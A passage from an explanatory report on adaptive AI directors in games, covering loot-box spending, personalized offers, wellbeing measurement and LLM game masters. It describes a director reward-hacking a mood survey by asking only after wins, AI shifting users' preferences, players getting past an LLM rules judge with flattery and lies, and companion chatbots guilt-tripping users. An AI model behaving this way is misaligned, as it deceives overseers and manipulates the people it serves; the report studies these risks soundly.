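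Meschik and colleagues surveyed Austrian students aged 10 to 19 in randomly chosen school classes, which should give a more typical sample. Among the 818 who had bought something in a game in the past year, the top 10% of spenders accounted for 61% of the spending, and their families were no wealthier than those of other buyers. The 32 students with a probable gambling disorder were 3.9% of buyers but accounted for 14.7% of spending, or about €640 each, compared with about €150 for everyone else. These figures cover all game purchases, and with only 32 students in the group, a few very large totals could change them a lot.

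Games differ in how much they depend on big spenders. The University of Southern Denmark (2023) identified four spending patterns among mobile games. In one, paying players spend fairly similar amounts, while in another the top 1% provide much of the revenue. The university's *Mobile Game Monetization* reports that nearly half of the players studied bought something in games with relatively even spending, but those games took in less than 10% of the money.

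The best evidence about what big spenders want comes from *What Makes Players Pay* (Amano and Simonov, 2024), which uses complete records for 2.5 million players of a free mobile puzzle game. In that game, 1.5% of players provided 90% of the revenue, nearly all of it through loot boxes containing characters who helped players win. Amano and Simonov wanted to know whether people bought the boxes for the characters or for the experience of opening the boxes.

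Because the boxes' contents were random, Amano and Simonov could study whether players valued the boxes for help with the game or for the opening itself. Two similar players could open the same kind of box and only one would get a strong character. If players want characters in order to play, the lucky one should then play more. Lucky ordinary players did play more, but big spenders who already had fairly strong characters hardly changed their behavior. Using a model of players' choices, Amano and Simonov estimated that help with the game accounted for almost 90% of the boxes' value to ordinary players. For big spenders, 97% of the value came directly from opening boxes.

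This is a problem for the argument from choice, because the model counts compulsive purchases as benefits, just like enjoyable ones. Big spenders were also about twice as prone to open another box simply because they had just opened one. That could reflect excitement, habit or loss of control.

Amano and Simonov simulated a complete ban on loot boxes and caps on spending. The ban, with no other changes to the game, reduced the value ordinary players got from playing by about 25%. The caps preserved most of the boxes' usefulness in the game while preventing the company from profiting from overspending, so the researchers prefer caps to a ban.

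They also simulated a harder game, in which big spenders paid more but ordinary players left. The existing difficulty balanced these two effects well for the company. In a game with one difficulty setting, the risk of losing ordinary players therefore gives big spenders some protection. A director that sets difficulty for each player could remove this protection by making the game harder only for those likely to pay.

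### Choosing the moment and the offer

The Activision patent that Sax and Ausloos cite, granted in 2017, describes how matchmaking could encourage purchases. In *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, the software:

1. finds an item that a player might want but doesn't have;
2. finds another player who has it;
3. puts the two in the same match;
4. records whether the first player buys the item.

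The second player might be an expert whom a beginner wants to imitate. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, the software could also follow a purchase with matches in which the new weapon works especially well, so that the buyer feels she spent her money wisely. The fourth step matters most for a director that learns, because it shows which pairings lead to sales.

Activision told Gwaltney (*Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*, 2017) that a research team working separately from its game studios filed the "exploratory" patent in 2015, and that no game used it. Like EA's patents, this one is weak evidence about what happens in actual games.

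There is much better evidence that games personalize their offers. *Personalized Bundle Recommendation in Online Games* (2021) describes a system that ran for more than a year in NetEase's *Love is Justice*. The system chose which bundles of items to show each player, using a model that was retrained every day. Over nearly three months, compared with hand-written rules, it raised the share of offers that led to a purchase by more than 60% and the value of sales by more than 15%. Most of the improvement came from matching expensive bundles to the right players. Sales figures don't measure whether those players were glad of their purchases.

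Several patents describe adjusting odds or prices for individual players, but it's difficult to verify whether games do so, according to Meschik and colleagues. A writer for the trade site Game Developer inferred, from outside the company, that Supercell's *Clash Royale* made individual offers based on players' habits and changed the contents of its boxes as players advanced. But odds that depend on a player's level aren't necessarily tailored to her weaknesses. Another Game Developer article reports that Nexon was fined about $9 million for manipulating loot box odds. That case shows a company can change odds to its advantage, but not that it gave worse odds to players who were more likely to keep paying.

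A director can influence spending without changing the odds, by choosing which offer to make and when. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has an 8% chance of buying a $5 bundle and a 1% chance of buying a $50 one. The expected revenue is 40 cents from the first and 50 cents from the second, so a director that maximizes revenue offers the second. If her chance of buying the $50 bundle rises to 2% when she has just lost three matches, the expected revenue rises to $1, so the director would make more money by waiting for a losing streak before offering it.

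If the same director also chooses her opponents, it can arrange three losses instead of waiting for them. Suppose the arranged losses make her one percentage point more likely to quit, and she would otherwise spend another $30 over the coming months. They then cost the studio 30 cents in expected future sales but gain it 50 cents today, so the director arranges them. It might also learn that she spends more when she is winning, as players did in the match-three experiment by Ascarza and colleagues, and give her easier matches.

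A studio could prevent this by keeping purchase data out of the systems that control difficulty and matchmaking. The shop could still time its offers, though. The player who has opened 80 boxes and is 20 short of the guaranteed sword could receive an offer of 20 boxes at midnight on payday. A director that served her interests might instead tell her that she has already spent $160 and whether her progress toward the guarantee will expire, then let her decide in the morning.

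## Whether a director can measure wellbeing without distorting it

A director needs some estimate of how a player is doing to serve her interests. Companies already have good ways to estimate what she will spend. *SHORE* (2025) describes a model of players' lifetime spending whose average prediction error in a live test was 48% lower than that of an existing method. The company could check those predictions against its sales records, but it has no comparable record of which players were glad they had played.

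### What player models infer

Skill is the easiest thing to infer, because the game records who won or how long a task took. The Sudoku software by González-Duque and colleagues starts with a rough estimate that a puzzle with 80 digits filled in takes 3 seconds and one with 17 takes 10 minutes, then revises it after timing the player on each puzzle. The software found a puzzle close to the target solving time in fewer than five tries, but it only estimates the player's speed and doesn't measure whether she likes Sudoku.

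Two equally skilled players can want different games. In *Adaptive Artificial Intelligence in Games*, Cowley and Charles (2016) contrast the "Conqueror," who wants a very hard challenge, with the "Wanderer," who wants almost none. A director that adapts only to skill may alienate both, but preferences are harder to infer than skill. Luo and colleagues describe research in which players' behavior predicted how closely they matched personas the researchers had programmed, but not the play styles the players saw in themselves.

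A studio can easily check a churn prediction by waiting to see whether the player leaves, but the predictions can still be poor. *CognitionNet* (2025) studied skilled, regular players of an online cash game, some of whom later visited less often and bet much less. A standard model was only about 60% accurate at distinguishing these "burnouts" from the players who carried on. It relied mostly on the time since the last game, the entry fee and the player's winnings.

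Researchers have tried to measure players' emotions from footage, button presses, faces, voices and body sensors. Luo and colleagues report that one system classified arousal in a survival shooter as high or low from the screen image, with 78% accuracy. Another estimated engagement in *The Division 2* from footage and gamepad actions with 64.5% accuracy, which rose to 72% when it was also given the part of the session the footage came from. Both studies left out moments with ratings close to the average. Those moments are the hardest to classify, and a working director would have to handle them too.

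General-purpose language models can also judge footage. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025) had several models label whether engagement was rising or falling in clips from 20 shooters. The best average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.60. It came from GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so newer ones may do better. But the correct answers came from five people who watched the clips rather than playing the games, and the researchers kept only the changes on which most of them agreed. The instructions also defined high engagement as "a feeling of tension, excitement, and readiness," which a player can have while hating the game. Even a model that matched those ratings perfectly might not detect whether the player was happy.

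Sometimes the available measures of emotion disagree. Luo and colleagues describe a model trained on how loudly people spoke in videos of themselves playing. In a test with 13 players, the model and the players' own reports picked the same level as the most intense, but the correlations with skin conductance were mostly negative. The researchers couldn't establish what anyone had felt from moment to moment. (The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not in games generally.)

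### Asking players

A director can use a questionnaire to ask players about their wellbeing directly, but a thorough one is long. The Player Experience Inventory has three questions on each of ten aspects of play, such as mastery and autonomy, and three more on enjoyment. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025), a study of a game that responds to heart rate, used it with a 20-item mood questionnaire, so participants answered 53 questions after each session. Study volunteers may tolerate this, but a player about to go to bed won't. Ubisoft's questionnaire on autonomy, competence and relatedness is shorter, with 21 items, according to *Exploring Asymmetric Roles in Mixed-Ability Gaming* (2021).

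Longer questionnaires are more reliable because errors in individual answers partly cancel. If a share r of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people, the standard formula for the average of k equally good questions is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the questions correlate with each other at r = 0.5, three questions give a reliability of 0.75 and ten give 0.91. A director that adapts to one person's answers needs this precision. A studio comparing two directors can use a single question, because errors also average out across people. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 people's answers has a standard error of 0.01.

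The long questionnaires also don't produce one number that a director could sensibly maximize. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), a paper on AI software development that used the Player Experience Inventory to evaluate a game, cites a validation study of 1,518 players. In that study, treating the inventory's ten aspects separately fitted the answers better than assuming a general level of player experience.

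The *PowerWash Simulator* research shows how little a survey can interrupt play. Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being*. Each pop-up contained one question, chosen at random from six. Pop-ups appeared at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart, and players could skip them. The game's developer couldn't access the database of answers. Over 222 days, 11,080 players gave about 726,000 answers. But these players had volunteered, they earned a cosmetic item for every 12 answers, up to five items, and they could return to the normal game at any time. People who disliked the questions or had tired of the game were probably underrepresented.

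Paying people to take part doesn't fully prevent missing data. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of High-Risk Gaming Behavior Using Wearable Devices*, offered Chinese students money to wear a wristband and answer questions every day for four weeks. They got complete data from 37 of 52 students with high-risk gaming habits and 23 of 31 others. The similar losses (29% and 26%) are somewhat reassuring, but the students with incomplete data could still have differed from those who finished.

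### When the measure becomes the objective

Suppose players rate their mood at 4.2 out of 5 after wins and 3.4 after losses, and they win half the time. If a share p of the survey's questions come after wins, the average rating is

4.2p + 3.4(1 − p) = 3.4 + 0.8p

Asking at random makes p = 0.5 and gives an average of 3.8. If the studio lets the director choose when to ask and trains it to raise the average, the director learns to ask only after wins, which raises the average to 4.2 without making anyone happier. Better maps that raised everyone's mood by 0.1 would increase the average by only a quarter as much.

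AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) groups it with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target, as a failure caused by optimizing a proxy. Language models trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them in much the same way.

Asking at random times prevents this trick but not others. In a survey that asks a fixed number of questions per hour of play, someone who plays 20 hours a week gives ten times as many answers as someone who plays two. A director could raise the average by keeping contented players in the game longer, even if their mood didn't improve. The studio can prevent that by averaging each player's answers first, so everyone counts equally.

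The director could also use bots to let everyone win 80% of the time, which the formula predicts would raise the average to 4.04. Players might really be happier, at least for a while. But they gave those ratings when they won half their matches, and a win may feel less satisfying once it is routine. The studio would have to keep collecting ratings to find out.

### Changing what players want

Honest answers to a well-timed survey can still mislead if the director has changed what the player cares about. For example, a player might like to explore, but the director keeps steering her toward ranked matches, which she dislikes at first. After a month she cares a great deal about her rank and rates her evenings higher than she used to. Her ratings are honest, but before the change she might have been horrified at the thought of becoming this player.

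Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a general mathematical form, building on earlier work about recommender systems. Standard methods train an AI on a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change with the person:

1. At time t, the world is in state s_t and the person is in "cognitive state" θ_t, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgment.
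2. The AI takes an action a_t.
3. The action can change both the world and the person.
4. The score for that step is R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which depends on which version of the person, θ, does the judging.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, n steps of conspiracy theories are worth

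−100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onward. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he will approve.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a person who can permanently change from one set of preferences to another. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the AI could ever get from the original person, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always change her. This complicates the defense of engagement that relies on measuring it over months. A longer window exposes some bad influence, such as clickbait that gradually reduces users' trust in a site, but it also gives the director more time to raise its score by changing what a player wants.

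The studio therefore has to decide which version of the player should judge the director:

| Who judges | What the director does with the explorer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The player at each moment | Pushes ranked matches if she will come to love them | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The player at the end | The same, and her early dislike counts for nothing | Leaves the director even freer to change her |
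| The player at the start | Keeps offering exploration, even if she tires of it | Locks in her old preferences |
| Every possible version of her | Acts only if no version would prefer that it had done nothing | May rule out almost everything |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, and find that every one either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. Optimizing for a person's original preferences can even be self-defeating. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an AI optimizing for that ambition helps him become one. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

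### Later work on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that influence is unavoidable, so designers should set limits on it. In their framework, the AI tries to improve a person's estimated wellbeing but may use only policies that respect certain constraints. These cover how far it shifts her preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it creates between her short-term wants and deeper values, and how much she regrets the result. They write the last constraint as

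J(τ) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, J(τ) is her dissatisfaction with it when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept.

The regret constraint relies on the judgment of a person the AI may have changed, so it needs the separate limit on how far preferences can shift. Someone must also choose the limits and estimate preferences that nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran offer an untested sketch of how this could work. They also point out that asking people what they want can shape their answers. For example, a director that asks a player every night whether she made progress might teach her to care about progress.

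Too much caution also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems built around people's past preferences can hold them to those preferences. A director could keep giving a woman of 25 the kind of game she loved at 15, and she might never learn that her tastes had changed.

Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who try to keep their preferences from drifting by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. They can be better off under a system that adapts to this behavior, even though they consume less. A director that optimized for engagement would treat the lower consumption as a failure. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers how far ahead users must think to steer an engagement-driven algorithm when impulse determines how long they stay. Many players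 won't want to plan their playing time around training the software.

Some field evidence suggests that these systems can reinforce their own effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a temporary change to people's recommendations kept affecting what they watched after it ended, apparently because the recommender had learned from their response. This is stronger evidence of a change in the software's behavior than in people's preferences. A week-long event in a game could similarly alter a director's model of a player, and the director might then keep giving her similar content. In *Preface*, the introduction to a workshop on AI and games, Villata, Rapp and colleagues (2025) call the long-term psychological effects of adaptive systems "still poorly understood."

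### Protecting the measure

A studio can start by separating the survey from the director. The *PowerWash Simulator* study did most of what is needed, with random questions and a separate database, but a message in the game warned players just before each question appeared. That would have to change, because a director that could detect the message might learn to cheer the player up first. The survey team should hide the schedule from the director, and the director shouldn't control anything that appears in the survey.

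The studio can find other problems by delaying its questions. A player who got out of bed to save her streak may report a good mood as she collects the prize, but say a week later that she wishes the streak didn't exist. But the explorer who now loves ranked matches would report no regret. To detect that kind of change, the studio could ask new players what they want from the game and compare their answers with what they say months later. A difference wouldn't prove that the director did anything wrong, since people's tastes change anyway. If players were assigned to directors at random and their tastes changed much more under one than under another, the studio should find out why.

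Several measures of wellbeing are harder for a director to manipulate than one, provided that the studio doesn't add them into a single score. A director maximizing a total could make a player feel very competent by taking away most of her choices. Separate minimums for competence and autonomy would prevent that. It also helps to choose measures that fail in different ways, such as mood during play, whether the player is glad a week later that she played, and whether play has been cutting into her sleep, because a director could probably inflate the answers to three questions about mood in the same way.

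The studio could also use wellbeing surveys to evaluate directors but never to train them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that an incentive has no effect on an AI's behavior if it doesn't enter the AI's decisions. A director that never receives survey results can't learn to manipulate them. This is the most useful of these remedies because it protects against tricks that nobody has thought of. But the director also can't learn from the surveys how to make players happier, so designers have to do that work.

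The studio still puts some pressure on the measure when it chooses which director to keep. Suppose it tests 20 equally good directors, and each average mood score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.09 above the true value by luck alone. Surveying a fresh sample of the winner's players would correct for luck, but it wouldn't reveal whether the director has a trick that reliably raises the score without improving wellbeing. A studio that repeats this contest every month is more likely to end up with such a director. Designers should look at what the winning director does differently before trusting its score.

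### Looking for players in trouble

Even an accurate average doesn't show which players need help. To find them, a director would have to examine individuals closely, and the evidence that this works is limited. Song and colleagues combined wristband data with questionnaires to identify high-risk gamers. Their best-known result is an AUROC of 0.86, meaning the model would rank a randomly chosen high-risk student above a randomly chosen low-risk one 86% of the time. Using only one source of data gave 0.81. But they tested the model on only about 30 students, left out everyone with a middling score, and defined high risk by a screening questionnaire rather than a clinical diagnosis.

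Kranas, Paxinou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, tried to identify players at risk of gaming disorder from play data alone. Their model correctly identified 80% of at-risk players and classified 90% of the others as not at risk. But all 1,000 players were simulated, and the researchers had written the rules that decided who was at risk. They say this doesn't establish clinical validity.

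Gambling companies have better data, but detecting gambling problems from it is still imperfect. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* cites a study by Auer and Griffiths in which two models predicted self-reported gambling problems from online casino accounts. They scored 0.73 and 0.67, compared with Song and colleagues' 0.86 on the same scale. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a review, notes that research on detecting gambling harm checks its models against proxies rather than clinical diagnoses.

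In the earlier example of a game with 10,000 players, 200 of whom had lost control of their play, a director with the simulated accuracy would flag 160 of the 200, miss 40, and wrongly flag 980 others. Only 14% of the flagged players would have a problem. (In the simulation, where 20% of players were at risk, the figure would be 67%.)

Whether six false alarms for every real case is too many depends on what the director does after flagging a player. If it only stops encouraging flagged players to continue and offers them a break, the 980 who were fine lose very little, but locking their accounts or writing to their parents would do them a lot of harm.

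The data needed for detection can be very personal. The strongest predictors in the wristband study were depression scores, heart rate and deep sleep. *Digital Phenotypes for Early Detection of Internet Gaming Disorder in Adolescent Students* collected sensor data from the tablets of 168 volunteers aged 13 and 14 during literature and mathematics lessons. The aim was to make such screening part of daily school life. A child could then be suspected of having a gaming disorder because of readings taken during a mathematics lesson, and she might find it hard to refuse the screening.

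A studio could also misuse what it learns about players' wellbeing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that a model that can identify someone's emotional vulnerabilities could use them to persuade that person. If a studio identifies players who can't stop playing, the team that runs the game's shop could target them as promising customers.

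When a studio already uses players' logs to predict spending, refusing to use them to measure wellbeing gives players little privacy and means that nobody uses the logs to help them. Some useful signs also need no new surveillance. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review of gambling research, lists signs such as canceling a withdrawal or asking to loosen one's own safety limits. A game could similarly detect that a player keeps raising her own time limit. *Unveiling Gamer Archetypes through Multi modal feature Correlations and Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found that regular breaks and scheduled play helped distinguish healthy from unhealthy habits.

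The studio should begin with protections that require no detection, such as never encouraging anyone to start another match after midnight. If it adds detection, Kranas and colleagues' design is a reasonable model because it processes data on the player's own device and excludes messages, screenshots and keystrokes. However, it also records how often people switch between applications, which a studio has little reason to collect. The risk score should stay on the device, be unavailable to the shop and the matchmaker, and trigger only an offer of help that the player can decline. Heart rate and depression scores should be collected only in a clinic or a program that players choose to join, because the gain from adding them is too small and uncertain to justify collecting them from every player.

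## Story directors and language models as game masters

Most directors choose from a short list of changes, such as an easier board, a different opponent or a later wave of zombies. A director that controls the story can also decide what the player finds out, whom she meets and how the adventure ends. Researchers have built such directors since the 1990s, often to serve the author's idea of a good story, a goal other than engagement or wellbeing. Large language models (LLMs) now let a director write scenes as well as choose them.

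### Searching for a good story

A drama manager chooses story events so that a player's free actions still form a good story. Nelson and Mateas (2005), in *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead*, built one for part of a text-based horror game in which the player investigates her husband's family. They reduced the story to plot points, such as finding a safe or opening a puzzle box, and recorded which ones had to come before others. The manager had five kinds of move:

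- make a plot point happen, for example by having a character volunteer a secret;
- give a hint that makes it more likely;
- block it for now;
- block it for the rest of the game;
- end the game.

The author then writes a scoring function for whole stories. Nelson and Mateas used seven features, each scored from 0 to 1, and let the author decide how much each one counts:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

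Some features favor stories in which events have a clear motive or the action doesn't move around town too much. Two others concern the manager's interference: how many choices the player has, and how likely she is to notice something suspicious. Without the feature for choices, a manager that could block enough events would leave the player with only the highest-scoring story.

After each plot point, the manager simulates what could follow each available move, using a model of what the player is likely to do, and picks the move with the highest expected score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character can either hint at where a key is or hand it over. The hint leads to a plot worth 0.70 and scores 0.90 for subtlety, while handing over the key leads to a plot worth 0.85 but scores 0.40 for subtlety. Handing over the key wins by 0.76 to 0.74 if the plot counts for 80% of the total and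 subtlety for 20%, but the hint wins by 0.76 to 0.72 if subtlety counts for 30%. The author therefore has to decide how much manipulation to accept for a better plot.

There were too many possible futures to search, so Nelson and Mateas's manager looked a short way ahead and sampled the rest. Its stories on average matched the 64th percentile of unmanaged ones. In 1997, Peter Weyhrauch had reported the 97th percentile for a manager in a smaller game. When Nelson and Mateas gave their manager more powerful moves, the stories scored worse than with no manager. These tests used simulated players and the author's own scoring function, so they don't show whether a person would have enjoyed the higher-scoring stories more.

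### Directors that learn from the player

Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2007), in *Interactive Storytelling*, tried to suit the player's taste instead. Their system, PaSSAGE, keeps a number for each of five styles of play: fighter, power gamer (who likes treasure), tactician, storyteller and method actor (who likes dramatic choices). When a player asks for a reward before helping someone, her power gamer number goes up. To choose the next encounter, the software scores each possible one by multiplying each of her numbers by the encounter's rating for that style and adding the results. In one recorded session, it offered a player a list of bounties because her power gamer number had reached 101. She wasn't interested, so the number fell to 61.

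Ninety students each played either the adaptive story or one of two fixed ones, all loosely based on "Little Red Riding Hood." Across all players, the evidence that the adaptive story was more fun reached 74% confidence, well short of the usual 95% threshold. It reached 93% among women who found the game easy to follow. But this group had only 59 people, and Thue and colleagues had looked at several subgroups, so chance could explain the difference.

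Harrison and Roberts (2014), in *Analytics-Driven Dynamic Game Adaption for Player Retention in a 2-Dimensional Adventure Game*, built a director to stop people from quitting. Their game takes about 25 minutes and asks players to complete nine quests in three stages. The software records whether a player accepts, rejects, abandons or completes each quest, and uses her last two actions, s, to estimate her chance of quitting at stage i:

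P(quit | i, s) = P(i | quit) · P(s | quit) · P(quit) / P(i, s)

For example, suppose that 47% of players quit overall, and that future quitters are twice as likely as finishers to have just rejected two quests at this stage. A player who has just rejected two quests then has a 64% chance of quitting. The director tries to steer players away from such patterns by choosing which quests nearby characters offer. It finds the five earlier players whose choices were most similar to the current player's, then gives the nearest character a quest that those five tended to complete. Sometimes it also places a quest that the player will probably reject, because rejecting one quest and completing another can be part of a pattern that predicts finishing.

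Players left 34.1% of 138 games unfinished with the director and 47.0% of 266 games without it. Harrison and Roberts collected the ordinary games first and the adaptive ones later, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A follow-up, *An Analytic and Psychometric Evaluation of Dynamic Game Adaption* (2015), reports that players of the adaptive versions of this game and a Scrabble-like one also had higher motivation and engagement scores. Retention here meant finishing a short game, and the director's objective did not reward keeping players after the last quest. This may be why retention and enjoyment seem to have risen together.

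*Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale* (Yu, Guzdial and colleagues, 2022) describes a director for a commercial game that learned whether each player preferred to build, craft, kill or collect things, and then offered more quests of that kind. In a weekend test with 208 usable player profiles, people with this director played for a median of 117 minutes, compared with 171 minutes for people who got random quests. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of quests they accepted.

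Yu and colleagues suggest that random quests may have worked like an unpredictable reward, because players only sometimes got one they liked. If so, a director maximizing playtime would learn to hold back the quests players prefer. But the game was unfinished, the players were friends and relatives of the developers, and the developers sometimes joined in. Another possible explanation is that random quests provided more variety.

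### How a language model runs a game

These directors choose among events that people wrote in advance. An LLM game master can respond to things nobody planned for, because it narrates the game, plays its characters and rules on the player's actions as they happen. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, describe a system that runs a simplified *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure in three rooms. A turn works roughly like this:

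1. The player describes an action in ordinary language.
2. A second LLM, the judge, checks the action against the rules, the story and the current room. It either passes the action on or explains why it isn't allowed.
3. The software assembles a prompt, which is the text the game master LLM works from. It contains the theme, a summary of the plot, the room, what each character can see and the last three phases of play.
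4. In combat, a 20-sided die determines the outcome.
5. The game master LLM describes what happens and writes a short summary for later prompts.

The summaries act as the system's memory. A whole adventure may be too long for the model to process at once, and long prompts cost more, so the system discards most of the original wording. It also attaches notes to places on the map. If a player smashes a vase, a note about it stays on that square, and the software adds the note to the prompt when someone returns. An event that isn't recorded in a summary or a note can disappear from the story.

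Other designs give the author more control. *Drama Llama* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around storylets, pieces of story that become available under certain conditions. Authors write these conditions in plain language instead of code, such as "when the player starts to distrust the mayor." Wang and colleagues (2026) use storylets in their system Dramamancer to change an LLM's prompt at chosen moments, because LLM drama managers may struggle with pacing and structure on their own. In *IF:CARGO*, a game described by Luo and colleagues, players make up rules in ordinary language, and an LLM translates them into a limited set of commands that the game's code checks before carrying them out.

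### What the tests found

Nine experienced role-players tried CriticaLLM. All said it respected the theme and the enemies acted believably, and eight found the story coherent. But eight also encountered strange behavior, seven found few interesting surprises, and six felt their choices had little or no effect. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the last problem to a conflict between following the original plot and adapting to the player, made worse by the short memory.

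The judge refused to let a female character explore alone because she was a girl, though it let a male character do so. It also rejected an arrow shot at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. The researchers tried 11 ways to get it to break the rules, including begging, flattery and lying about what the rulebook allowed. These usually failed, but six of the nine players said the judge's checks were easy or fairly easy to get around.

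The four models in these tests, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Luo and colleagues report, for instance, that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a playable shooter from one prompt in about eight hours. Newer models would probably make fewer memory errors and apply rules more accurately, but someone would still have to decide how far a player may depart from the plot.

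Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, measured that tension by running one story under three managers. The player is the hunter in "Little Red Riding Hood," and if he kills the wolf too early, the story can reach a dead end. The "open" manager turns almost any command into a new action. The "repair" manager does the same until the story gets stuck, then searches for new events that would make an ending possible. In the third version, LLM-driven characters act for themselves every turn. The scores run from 0 to 1:

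| Property | Open | Repair | Independent characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player's proposals accepted | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's control over events | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author's plan preserved | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Story kept finishable | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the share of stories that reached an ending from 52% to 80%, but the manager accepted fewer of the player's ideas. Independent characters left the player free to act but almost entirely abandoned the author's plan. An LLM played the hunter in all 300 sessions, so the scores describe the managers' behavior, not player enjoyment. CriticaLLM's players also noticed that an accepted action doesn't always matter.

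The evidence from writers is even more limited. Sun and colleagues had six people write with Drama Llama and reported early signs that it could produce coherent stories with believable characters. None of these studies followed players for months.

### AI characters in commercial games

*AI Dungeon*, a text adventure from 2019, is the best-known game with an LLM as game master. Players type whatever they like and the model continues the story. Berlaimont and colleagues note that it uses no dice and has had trouble with inappropriate content. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* that it also keeps no explicit record of the state of the world. Without one, a dead character can reappear if the model loses track of the death.

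Large studios have mostly started with single characters. In January 2025, the publisher Krafton and the chipmaker Nvidia announced PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooter *PUBG* meant to talk with the player, find equipment and fight beside her. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic quickly issued a fix.

A teammate like PUBG Ally isn't a director if it controls only its own actions, but it becomes part of one if the studio also uses it to decide when the player gets help, what she hears about the shop or whether she starts another match. Luo and colleagues conclude that sustained adaptation during play is still less established than AI that plays games with clear rules. The commercial examples therefore show that LLM characters can work in popular games, but give little evidence of how playing with one for months would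 affect a player.

### What language changes about the objective

Designers can review every board in a match-three game but not every sentence an LLM might write, so it is harder to protect players from an LLM game master by banning particular moves. If a studio forbade the game master from mentioning login streaks, a model optimized for return visits might still have a character tell the player that he'll wait by the gate every evening.

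Such lines are more powerful when the game remembers what a player has said. If she mentions in March that her father is ill, a companion character can ask about him in April. She may be touched, and the conversation may do her good. But if she plays longer when the character asks about her father, a director optimizing for engagement may keep bringing him up, whether or not she wants to talk about him.

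When a character acts as a friend, closing the game in the middle of a conversation can also feel rude, even to a player who knows that the character is software. California's law on companion chatbots may already cover some of these characters. The relationship could be one of the best things about the game, so a studio that cared about wellbeing wouldn't necessarily remove it, but would make sure that the character never used the player's affection to stop her from leaving.

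The objective can also be harder to find when a studio uses an LLM. EA's engineers wrote down the quantity that their difficulty system maximized, but a studio using an LLM may write only "tell an exciting story" in the prompt. The company that trained the model may also have rewarded it for answers that users liked. If the studio then tries ten versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the longest sessions, it is optimizing for engagement, even though the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

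### Evidence from companion chatbots

Companion apps, in which people talk to an AI friend or partner, give the clearest evidence of what such characters can do. Players of an adventure game might respond differently, though, because companion apps usually have no quest to finish and people open them for companionship.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered roughly 40% of them with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss or acting as if they could physically hold her back. One app, the wellness-focused Flourish, did none of this, so LLM chatbots don't inevitably behave this way.

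The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because people who get an ordinary goodbye mostly just leave. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This is a direct counterexample to the argument from choice, since the log would record the angry replies as engagement.

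The manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, which supports defenders of engagement who want to measure it over months. But clingy and coercive replies drew the strongest reactions, so a director trained on long-term retention might stop using guilt and keep the subtler hints about what the user will miss.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this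 advantage shrank among heavy users.

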